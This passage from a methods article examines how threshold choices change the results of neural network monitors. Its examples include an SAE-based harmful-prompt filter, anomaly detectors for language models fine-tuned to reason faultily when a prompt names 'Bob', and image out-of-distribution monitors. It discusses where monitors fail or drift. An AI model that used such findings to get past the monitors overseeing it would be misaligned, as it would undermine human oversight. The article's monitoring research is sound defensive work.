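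One reason may be that the same tolerance covers a larger share of the units in a smaller layer. Two mismatches are 5% of 40 units and almost 10% of 21. But expressing the tolerance as a percentage would not make the monitors agree, since the digit monitor lost nearly half its correct alarms at a tolerance of 1, or 2.5% of its units. Cheng and colleagues recommend using labelled validation data to increase the tolerance until alarms usually coincide with errors. Their published figures also come from validation images, so the highlighted settings still need to be tested on new data.

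### When a sparse feature counts as active

The activation threshold is harder to choose for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) studied which features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small fire together in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. One of their measures, sufficiency, is the rate at which the earlier feature and the later one fire on the same token (a word or piece of a word).

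They counted a feature as active when it reached 20% of its own maximum activation over 17.5 million tokens. They rejected a single absolute threshold because maximum activations vary widely between features, so one feature might never reach a threshold that another exceeds almost every time it fires.

Setting the threshold as a share of each feature's maximum activation puts all features on a common scale, but the maximum is a single extreme value. If a feature usually fires at a strength of 2 and once reached 30, a 20% threshold is 6, so its usual firings don't count. The maximum, and so the threshold, can also only rise as researchers run more text through the model.

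A quantile threshold is less sensitive to one extreme value. However, most features are zero on the great majority of tokens, so even a high quantile can be zero, and then any activation, however faint, exceeds the threshold. Taking the quantile over only the non-zero activations, as Myllyaho and colleagues did for whole networks, avoids this.

Another option is the feature's mean plus some number of standard deviations. This threshold depends on how often the feature fires as well as how strongly. For a feature that always fires at the same strength a, on a share p of tokens, the mean is pa and the standard deviation is a√(p(1 − p)). The resulting thresholds, as percentages of a, are:

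| Share of tokens on which the feature fires | 20% of maximum | 95th percentile of all activations | Mean + 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 20% | 0% | 3% |
| 1% | 20% | 0% | 31% |
| 10% | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The last two methods are lenient with rare features and strict with common ones. For the feature that fires on 10% of tokens, both thresholds equal its only firing strength, so it would never exceed them. Real features vary in strength, and only their stronger firings would count. The choice of method matters a great deal for a monitor of rare events, because it determines whether weak firings of rare features are counted.

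### A comparison of threshold strategies

In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) compared several of these strategies in a filter that blocks harmful prompts. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on activations from the first block of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. They kept 134 features that seemed to respond to meaningful content and set each one's threshold using a quantile, the mean plus a number of standard deviations, or the highest observed activation. They then used five rules to turn the firings into a decision to block or allow the prompt.

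For each rule they searched a grid of settings and reported the one with the largest gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, on 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts:

| Rule for blocking a prompt | Best threshold for a feature | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 134 features fire | 95th percentile | 0% | 0% |
| Any feature fires | Mean + 3.5 SD | 92.8% | 91.2% |
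| At-least-k, with k = 8 | Mean + 3 SD | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| Total-fire, with K = 10 | Mean + 3 SD | 70.0% | 23.6% |
| At least 8 features fire on the same token | Mean + 2.5 SD | 78.8% | 21.6% |

(The paper prints the same formula for at-least-k and total-fire, so it is unclear how the two rules differ.)

Thresholds set at the mean plus 2.5 to 3.5 standard deviations scored best under every rule except the first, which blocked nothing at its best setting and so cannot be used to compare strategies. This is weak evidence for the method. Aswal and Hudelot publish only the winning settings, so readers cannot tell whether the quantiles came close. With 250 prompts of each kind, the gap between the two rates has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a narrow win could be luck. They also do not describe using separate data to choose the settings, so the winning scores are probably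 too high.

The thresholds come from activations on 1,500 harmful training prompts and no harmless ones, which may be one reason why even the best rule blocked more than a fifth of the harmless test prompts. Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, blocked 39.2% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, but the best rule still ranks higher by the researchers' score. If 100 of 10,000 prompts were harmful, the best rule would block about 79 of them along with 2,138 harmless prompts, while Llama Guard would block about 39 harmful prompts and no harmless ones.

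### Five definitions of failure

*Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of a criterion more clearly, because it applies five of them to the same results. It trains a language model to write text that strongly activates a given feature of another model, which tests whether the feature can be expressed in text. This method is not a monitor, but it also needs a criterion for when a feature counts as active.

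The writing model produced eight texts for each of 1,998 features. Under the main criterion, a feature failed if none of its eight texts pushed it above the SAE's own activation threshold, about 1.58. Other criteria compared the feature's activation on its best text with its peak in a large body of ordinary text, or with its activation on texts written for other features. For each criterion, the researchers also measured how well a feature's rarity predicted failure, using the AUROC, which here is the chance that a random failed feature is rarer than a random successful one.

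| A feature fails if its best text | Features failing | AUROC of rarity |
|---|---|---|
| Stays below the SAE's threshold | 11.6% | 0.846 |
| Stays below 10% of the feature's peak | 12.4% | 0.855 |
| Stays below 50% of the peak | 24.6% | 0.768 |
| Stays below the peak | 71.6% | 0.579 |
| Does no better than texts written for other features | 8.7% | 0.555 |

The failure rate ranges from 8.7% to 71.6% depending on the criterion, although the texts and activations are identical. De Schamphelaere and colleagues conclude that tightening the criterion does not change which features fail, and that rarity remains the main predictor except under the last criterion. The table supports this only for the first three rows. Requiring a text to exceed the peak adds about 1,200 failures to the original 231. Most of the common features then fail too, and rarity predicts failure only slightly better than chance.

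The link with rarity still holds over a useful range of thresholds. Moving from the SAE's threshold, which is an absolute value, to 10% of each feature's peak barely changed either column. Because these thresholds are defined differently, their agreement is more informative than agreement between two nearly equal absolute thresholds would be.

Other choices also affected the results. When the researchers deliberately sampled more rare features, the failure rate under the main criterion rose from 11.6% to 34.1%. On a separate set of 512 features, the chance of activating a feature rose from 83% with one text to 89% with eight and 94% with 64. Any report of a failure rate should therefore include the criterion, the sampling method and the number of attempts.

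### Leaving out the rare features

Researchers often exclude rare features because these features have too few examples to study. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how reliably a feature fires on new text that resembles its known examples. They had a language model write ten such texts per feature and defined sensitivity as the share that made the feature fire. They skipped features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens and acknowledge that this biases the results towards common features.

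A second filter, unrelated to rarity, removed features that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Across 112 SAEs, it excluded 36% of the features and raised mean sensitivity from 0.830 to 0.983. In the largest SAEs from a different collection, with about a million features each, it excluded 79%. A reader who saw only the 0.983 mean might conclude that nearly all features are reliable, but that mean covers only features that had already passed a similar test.

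The main finding, that larger SAEs have less sensitive features, held at every cut-off the researchers tried for the second filter. It also held when they reweighted features so that all SAEs had the same mix of common and rare ones. But reweighting cannot bring back features that the first filter already removed.

The removal of rare features may explain why two studies appear to disagree about whether rarity affects sensitivity. Among the 2,061 features that Tian and colleagues kept from one large SAE, sensitivity had almost no correlation with how often a feature fires (−0.06). De Schamphelaere and colleagues included rare features in a similar comparison. They gave a language model 16 examples of each feature and asked it for new text, which activated 84.5% of features in the rarest quarter and at least 97.6% in each of the other quarters. The studies used different models and SAEs, but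 if low sensitivity occurs mainly among the rarest features, a study that removes them will not find it.

Someone building a rare co-activation monitor also has to choose a threshold for pairs of features. Balcells and colleagues counted how many pairs fired together 10 times or fewer. Between two middle layers of GPT-2 small, this was at least 96% of pairs after 2 million tokens, but 86% after 10 million. With about 604 million pairs, some 60 million passed 10 co-activations because the researchers used more text. A threshold on the rate of co-activation would depend less directly on the amount of text, but the estimated rates would rest on just as few co-activations. Excluding poorly measured pairs is reasonable if the engineer reports how many were excluded, because these are also the pairs most likely to look rare.

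### The same detectors on different tasks

The comparisons so far varied the threshold on the same data. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) instead ran the same detectors on many tasks. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt named a character like "Alice", and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it named one like "Bob". They trained the detectors on easy Alice questions, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob questions among harder ones with new names.

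One detector counts the SAE features that fire on a test question but never fired in the trusted data. This is close to a rarity count on single units with the threshold set to zero. On Llama, its AUROC averaged over layers was 0.998 for addition and 0.999 for multiplication, but 0.499 for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The results for all detectors together show how much depended on the task. "Best" is the highest AUROC that any detector reached:

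| Task | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, mean | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Sentence inference | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529* | 0.558* |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524* | 0.583* |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415* | 0.572* |

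The asterisks mark tasks on which Llama did not learn to treat the two characters differently. On those tasks there was nothing to detect, so an AUROC near 0.5 does not show that the detectors failed. City populations and sentiment are fairer tests because Llama did learn the difference. The average detector still did no better than guessing on these two tasks.

Picking the best detector can inflate the score. In the marked cells, where there was no anomaly to find, the best detector still scored up to 0.583. Llama's best score of 0.581 on city populations is therefore no evidence of a signal, but its 0.741 on sentiment may be.

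No detector worked across all models and tasks. For Mistral on sentence inference, a detector that compares a question's activations with nearby trusted examples scored 0.513. The same comparison scored 0.957 when it used estimates of how each part of the network affected the answer instead of activations. On addition the two scored almost the same, 0.999 and 0.981, so a researcher who chose between them on that task would not have seen the large gap on sentence inference.

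Agreement between detectors gave little reassurance either. Across Llama's tasks and layers, the SAE count's scores correlated at 0.99 with those of a standard distance measure on raw activations. Johnston and colleagues suggest that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions and therefore succeed and fail together, as overlapping settings in a sweep do.

Changing only the inputs could lower the scores. In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every anomalous one used Bob. When the researchers added more names, one detector's AUROC on Mistral fell sharply on many of the tasks they compared and rose on only one. The detector had apparently been detecting an unfamiliar name as well as unusual reasoning.

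The tasks are artificial, and two of them were severely flawed. In the city populations task, every trusted answer was "true" and every normal test answer was "false", and the science questions were almost as lopsided. But Mistral's detectors still did well on populations, and detectors failed on the sentiment task even though it had no such large shift.

### The same monitors on different kinds of unfamiliar input

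Image monitors vary in the same way. Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024), in *Monitizer*, built a tool for tuning and comparing monitors, and ran 19 of them at default settings on a network trained on handwritten digits. Here are the AUROCs of four monitors for five kinds of unfamiliar image:

| Unfamiliar images | GradNorm | MDS | Energy | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with random noise | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
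| Digits with higher contrast | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Digits with inverted colours | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Rotated digits | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Japanese characters | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

GradNorm was the best monitor on noisy digits and among the worst on inverted ones. Its AUROC of 0.00 on inverted digits means it ranked virtually all of them as more normal than ordinary digits. An alarm threshold low enough to catch them would also flag nearly every ordinary digit, so a threshold tuned on noisy digits would be useless for inverted ones.

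MDS, which measures distance from the training activations, scored above 0.6 on all five, so it would be a sensible default for this network. However, Azeem and colleagues warn that its results can change when the same code runs on a different type of processor. They left out another monitor because it has no single threshold and therefore no AUROC.

Their tool lets an engineer tune a monitor for a chosen kind of unfamiliar input, for example by maximising detection of blurry images while accepting at least 70% of familiar ones. It tunes the monitor on validation images and tests it on separate images. This prevents the engineer from reusing the test data, but it cannot show how the monitor will handle a kind of input that appears in neither set.

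A monitor's signal can also survive a change of inputs that shifts the right threshold. This happened with SpecGuard, described in September 2026, which uses token acceptance rates instead of activations. Gao's AgentDojo monitors, which exceeded their false-alarm budget on new cases, had a similar problem. Engineers can correct a shifted threshold by recalibrating on recent harmless inputs. If the signal has disappeared, as it seems to have done for Llama on city populations, recalibration can restore the false-alarm rate but not the monitor's ability to detect anything.

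### Which approach the evidence favours

The studies that varied a cut-off on fixed data show why papers should report every setting. Each row of the digit results is accurate, but the monitor catches most errors in one row and misses most of them in another. The results for the five failure criteria also support reporting every setting, and the full table lets readers check the researchers' own summary, which holds for only part of the range.

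*LLMSymGuard* shows the need to fix the setting before the test. A full table would have shown how close the losing strategies came, but new prompts would still be needed to measure how well the winner works. The moving thresholds of SpecGuard and AgentDojo also support deciding in advance, but engineers should fix the rule for calibrating a threshold and reapply it when the inputs change, because a fixed number may not carry over.

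A threshold-free measure was the right first step for the quirky models. AUROC showed that some detectors had almost no signal on some tasks, which a low detection rate at one threshold could not have shown. The best score still came from a search over detectors and layers, so using AUROC did not prevent selection.

Correcting for the number of settings is less useful here, because few of these results depend on a p-value. The correction would help readers judge whether the best of many detectors beat chance, but only a test on sentiment could have shown that a detector with a nearly perfect score on addition would fail there.

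## What a report of a threshold sweep should contain

Researchers can combine the four approaches in a single study. They sweep many settings on development data, compare them by AUROC, publish every result, and correct any p-values for the number of tests. They then choose one setting, fix it along with a calibrated alarm threshold, test the resulting monitor once on new data, and report its detection and false-alarm rates.

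### Exploratory sweeps and confirmatory tests

A report should state whether each number came from the sweep or from the test of the locked setting. The sweep is exploratory and shows how much the results depend on the thresholds and which settings are worth testing properly. The test of the locked setting is confirmatory because the researchers stated what they would test before they saw the data.

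Medical researchers have rules for reporting cut-offs, because a diagnostic test, like a monitor, compares a measurement with a cut-off. *STARD 2015*, a minimum list of items for reports on the accuracy of such tests, requires researchers to define and justify each cut-off, "distinguishing prespecified from exploratory" (checklist on the EQUATOR Network website). The *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* apply the same rule to dentistry and explain that choosing a cut-off to maximise performance risks overestimating accuracy. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) added or modified 18 items for tests that use AI.

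Many studies fall short of this standard. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, a review of a blood test for infections in newborns, reports that in 16 of 18 studies, researchers apparently chose the cut-offs after seeing the results. *Bias in diagnostic accuracy estimates due to data-driven cutoff selection* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2020) describes a related habit. Researchers find that the best cut-off in a small sample differs from the usual one, and argue that their patients need a different cut-off. Chance variation between small samples could also explain the difference.

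For a monitor, the two parts of the study call for different information:

| Item | Exploratory sweep | Confirmatory test |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Every setting, with reasons for the range | The one locked setting |
| Settings run | Total, including abandoned ones | Any others tried on the test data |
| Primary setting | Which one, or a statement that there was none | Which one, and when the researchers fixed it |
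| Effect size | With an interval for every setting | With an interval |
| Correction | Method, and the tests it covers | None for a single test |
| Detection rate | Optional | At a stated false-alarm rate, on untouched data |
| Trained networks | Number | Number |
| p-values | Exact | Exact |
| Scores | For every input and setting | For every input |

### Before the sweep

The report should explain why the grid covers the range it does. The 2022 co-activation grid, for example, left out strict activation thresholds. A wider grid may include settings where the monitor fails, which are worth reporting. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a guide for computing and electrical engineering researchers, Krishnamachari (2026) considers a short account of where a method doesn't help more credible than an unbroken series of successes.

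Researchers should also count the settings they abandon, because each one was another chance to find a good result. Krishnamachari advises them to decide beforehand what counts as a failed run, to report how many they excluded, and never to exclude a run because its outcome was unfavourable. A crash may justify excluding a run, but a score of zero on every image does not, because it shows that the monitor cannot work at that setting.

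If there is a primary setting, the report should name it and point to a dated record of that choice, such as a public registration. The record should also name the primary measure, because someone who sweeps nine settings and can choose among AUROC, detection rate and mean count has 27 results to pick from.

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist of 32 questions for science that relies on machine learning. It similarly requires researchers to explain how they selected the model they report, how they tuned its settings, and why their measure of performance suits the task.

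### Effect sizes before p-values

Krishnamachari recommends reporting the effect size first, then its confidence interval and the conditions under which it holds, and the p-value last. The perceptron in the 2022 experiment shows why. With the activation threshold at zero, its p-value was 0.0, but the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC, calculated from the published counts, was 0.506 to 0.519, which is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

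An effect size is also harder to misread than a p-value. A p-value does not give the probability that the groups differ, but Myllyaho and colleagues describe a p-value below 0.05 as more than 95% certainty that they do.

The report should give exact p-values so that readers can apply their own correction for multiple tests. A p-value is never zero, so one printed as "0.0" has been rounded. If it could be anything below 0.0005, readers cannot tell whether it passes the Bonferroni limit for 200 tests, which is 0.00025. For a permutation test, the report should give the number of shuffles, since 9,999 shuffles cannot produce a p-value below 0.0001. It should also list the tests that the correction covers, because the same result can pass a correction for nine settings and fail one for 36.

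To conclude from a sweep that the threshold hardly matters, researchers need more than a lack of significant differences between settings, because a small study may miss real ones. Krishnamachari suggests stating in advance the largest difference that would count as "the same", then checking that the whole 95% interval for the difference lies within that margin. With a margin of 0.03 in AUROC, an interval from −0.01 to 0.02 would support the claim, and one from −0.04 to 0.06 would not.

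### How many networks

The report should state how many networks the researchers trained, because more test images cannot make up for too few networks. Krishnamachari describes a similar mistake, in which a researcher simulates a million data packets in one run and calculates a tiny margin of error from them. The packets share the same simulated conditions, so they count as only one observation.

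Krishnamachari suggests at least 10 random seeds and preferably 30. The number needed depends on how much results vary between networks. For a conventional 80% chance of detecting an effect of size Δ at the 0.05 level, the guide gives the approximation

n ≈ 8 / (Δ/s)²,

where s is the standard deviation between runs. If AUROC varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.06, a researcher needs about 12 networks to detect an average AUROC of 0.55 instead of 0.50.

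### Scores that others can reanalyse

A score file lists each input's group and its score at every setting, for every network. It should also identify which inputs were used for development, calibration and testing, and which belong together, such as frames from the same video. For the 2022 experiment, the file would have needed only nine counts for each of 10,000 images per network. With those counts, readers could have calculated standard deviations and detection rates and run a permutation test for the three CNNs, which the published tables do not allow.

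Researchers should publish the score file with the paper instead of offering it on request. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share their data. The study found that 93% did not. Publishing code is valuable but not always enough for others to reproduce the results. Kapoor and colleagues also cite two editors who spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers from their code and data, and succeeded with 7. With a score file, readers can check the statistics without running the network, but they can't detect a mistake in how the researchers produced the scores.

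### A worked model

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, followed many of these steps. They tested whether a probe can predict, before a language model answers a physics problem, that an irrelevant detail will change the model's confidence. They wrote 155 families of problems, each with four versions that differ only in such a detail. In one family, the task is to find an object's kinetic energy, and only the floor area of the laboratory varies.

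For each family, they measured the largest drop in the model's log-probability of the correct answer. They labelled the family sensitive if the drop was at least 0.5 nats, meaning the probability fell by at least 39%. They chose this threshold from a pilot with 30 families and registered it on 14 June 2026, before training any probe.

This threshold defines the labels, not the activations. In a co-activation monitor, moving the activation threshold changes the scores but leaves the problem inputs the same. Here, moving the threshold changes which families count as problems:

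| Label threshold (nats) | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.724 |
| 0.2 | 0.727 |
| 0.3 | 0.722 |
| 0.4 | 0.746 |
| 0.5 (registered) | 0.731 |
| 1.5 (highest AUROC) | 0.782 |

At a threshold of 0.1 nats, 87 families were sensitive, and at 0.5, 70 were. The probe's task therefore changes slightly with the threshold, and a higher AUROC may only mean that the task is easier. Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar case in which the popularity cut-off for including social media posts strongly affected how well researchers could predict a post's reach.

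Mishra and colleagues state that the registered threshold was not the most favourable one. They list the AUROC for the first five thresholds and the maximum, and graph the rest of the sweep, up to 2 nats. Reporting the full sweep matters because AUROC varies by only 0.024 across the first five thresholds but by 0.060 across all of them.

However, they give no intervals for the individual thresholds. Their main result at 0.5 nats is an AUROC of 0.760, but the sweep gives 0.731 at the same threshold. They say the sweep was a separate run but don't explain the gap, which is larger than the differences between the first five thresholds.

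The choice of the probe's layer was less protected against cherry-picking. The 0.760 comes from the best of 28 layers, and Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that its interval, 0.675 to 0.838, does not account for this search. They could have chosen the layer separately within each training set, as they did for the probe's regularisation strength.

They also report that the probe caught 20 of the 70 sensitive families at a 10% false-alarm rate. A simpler classifier that used the model's uncertainty about its next word caught 25, although its AUROC was only 0.727. They set both alarm thresholds on the same families they used to measure detection, so both counts may be too high.

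Mishra and colleagues froze a probe and tested it on 15 families built afterwards. Its AUROC was 0.820, meaning it ranked 41 of 50 pairs of sensitive and stable families correctly. In some families, the irrelevant detail was a second quantity in the same units as the answer. In the others, the problem stated the same quantity in different units. The paper's AUROCs for each type imply that the probe ranked 26 of 28 pairs correctly when the two families were of different types, but only 15 of 22 when they were of the same type. As Mishra and colleagues point out, the probe gave high scores to the unit-conversion problems, most of which happened to be sensitive. Both groups are too small for a firm conclusion.

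They released the probe's predictions and each family's label. They also mention later experiments on a second model, which they call exploratory and base no claims on. Their record of abandoned work is less complete, since they count 182 logged runs but their registry of experiments covers only about 70% of them.

### A specimen report

Suppose researchers train ten networks without one class of images and sweep the thresholds of a rare co-activation monitor. All the figures below are invented. A selective report might read:

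> Rare co-activations reveal unfamiliar images. With the activation threshold at the median and the rarity threshold at 1%, unfamiliar images had significantly more rare co-activations than familiar ones (p = 0.0, AUROC = 0.78).

A full report of the same work might read:

> We trained ten networks from different random seeds, all without the same class. On development images, we combined three activation thresholds, from zero (which counts every firing) to the median (which ignores the weaker half), with four rarity thresholds, giving twelve settings. At a rarity threshold of 0.01%, every image scored zero, so we left those three settings out of the table but included them in Holm's correction, which covers all twelve. On 3 March, before training these networks, we registered the 10th percentile with a 1% rarity threshold as our primary setting, based on a pilot with two other networks.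 For intervals and p-values, we treated each network as one observation and compared the mean AUROC with 0.5. We then ran the primary setting once on new images. The mean AUROC was 0.59 (95% interval 0.55 to 0.63, p = 0.001). We had calibrated the alarm thresholds on 1,000 separate familiar images for a false-alarm limit of 5%. The monitors flagged 3.9% of familiar test images and 7% of unfamiliar ones (95% interval 5% to 9%), which is too few for flagging single images. We have not tested other missing classes. The score file covers every image, network and setting.

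| Activation threshold | Rarity threshold | Mean AUROC (95% interval) | p-value | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5% | 0.55 (0.51–0.59) | 0.012 | No |
| Zero | 1% | 0.57 (0.53–0.61) | 0.005 | Yes |
| Zero | 0.1% | 0.52 (0.48–0.56) | 0.24 | No |
| 10th percentile | 5% | 0.56 (0.52–0.60) | 0.004 | Yes |
| 10th percentile | 1% (primary) | 0.60 (0.56–0.64) | 0.0005 | Yes |
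| 10th percentile | 0.1% | 0.54 (0.49–0.59) | 0.10 | No |
| Median | 5% | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.012 | No |
| Median | 1% | 0.63 (0.56–0.70) | 0.003 | Yes |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.47 (0.41–0.53) | 0.27 | No |

Every number in the selective report is correct, but its AUROC of 0.78 was the highest of 120 results, from twelve settings on ten networks. The same setting averaged only 0.63 across the networks. The p-value came from one network's images, so it gave no information about the other nine networks. The selective report also omits that the signal disappeared at a stricter rarity threshold and that the locked monitor missed 93% of unfamiliar images. The full report still supports the finding that the counts contain a weak signal that reappeared on new images.

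### When space or computing time is short

Most of these items require little computing time. Once researchers have stored a network's activations, they can recount rare co-activations at other thresholds without further training. Extra networks take the most computing time, since each requires its own training run. When that time is limited, a few well-separated settings on several networks are more informative than a fine grid on one. Most researchers can't train ten large language models, but they can test several existing ones and report how many they tested. Mishra and colleagues used three models and limited their main claims to one of them.

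To save space, the full table and the score file can go in an appendix or an online archive. The main text should give priority to what only the researchers know, which is how many settings they ran, which one was primary, when they fixed that choice, and whether they had already looked at the test data. Two or three sentences are enough. Readers with the score file can calculate intervals, exact p-values, corrections and detection rates, but few will, so the main result should always include its interval and detection rate.

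Kapoor and colleagues accept that another checklist may seem a burden. They dropped items that would apply to few studies, and leave authors and referees to decide which of the rest are relevant. They cite evidence that a checklist can work without being compulsory. In 2018, about half the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, included code and data. The next year, the organisers introduced a checklist recommending both, and the share rose to over 75%, although other changes may have contributed.

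Some networks, such as CNN-shirt, make too few errors to split into development and test sets. In that case, researchers can publish the full sweep, but they should describe all of it as exploratory and leave the confirmatory test to a later study.
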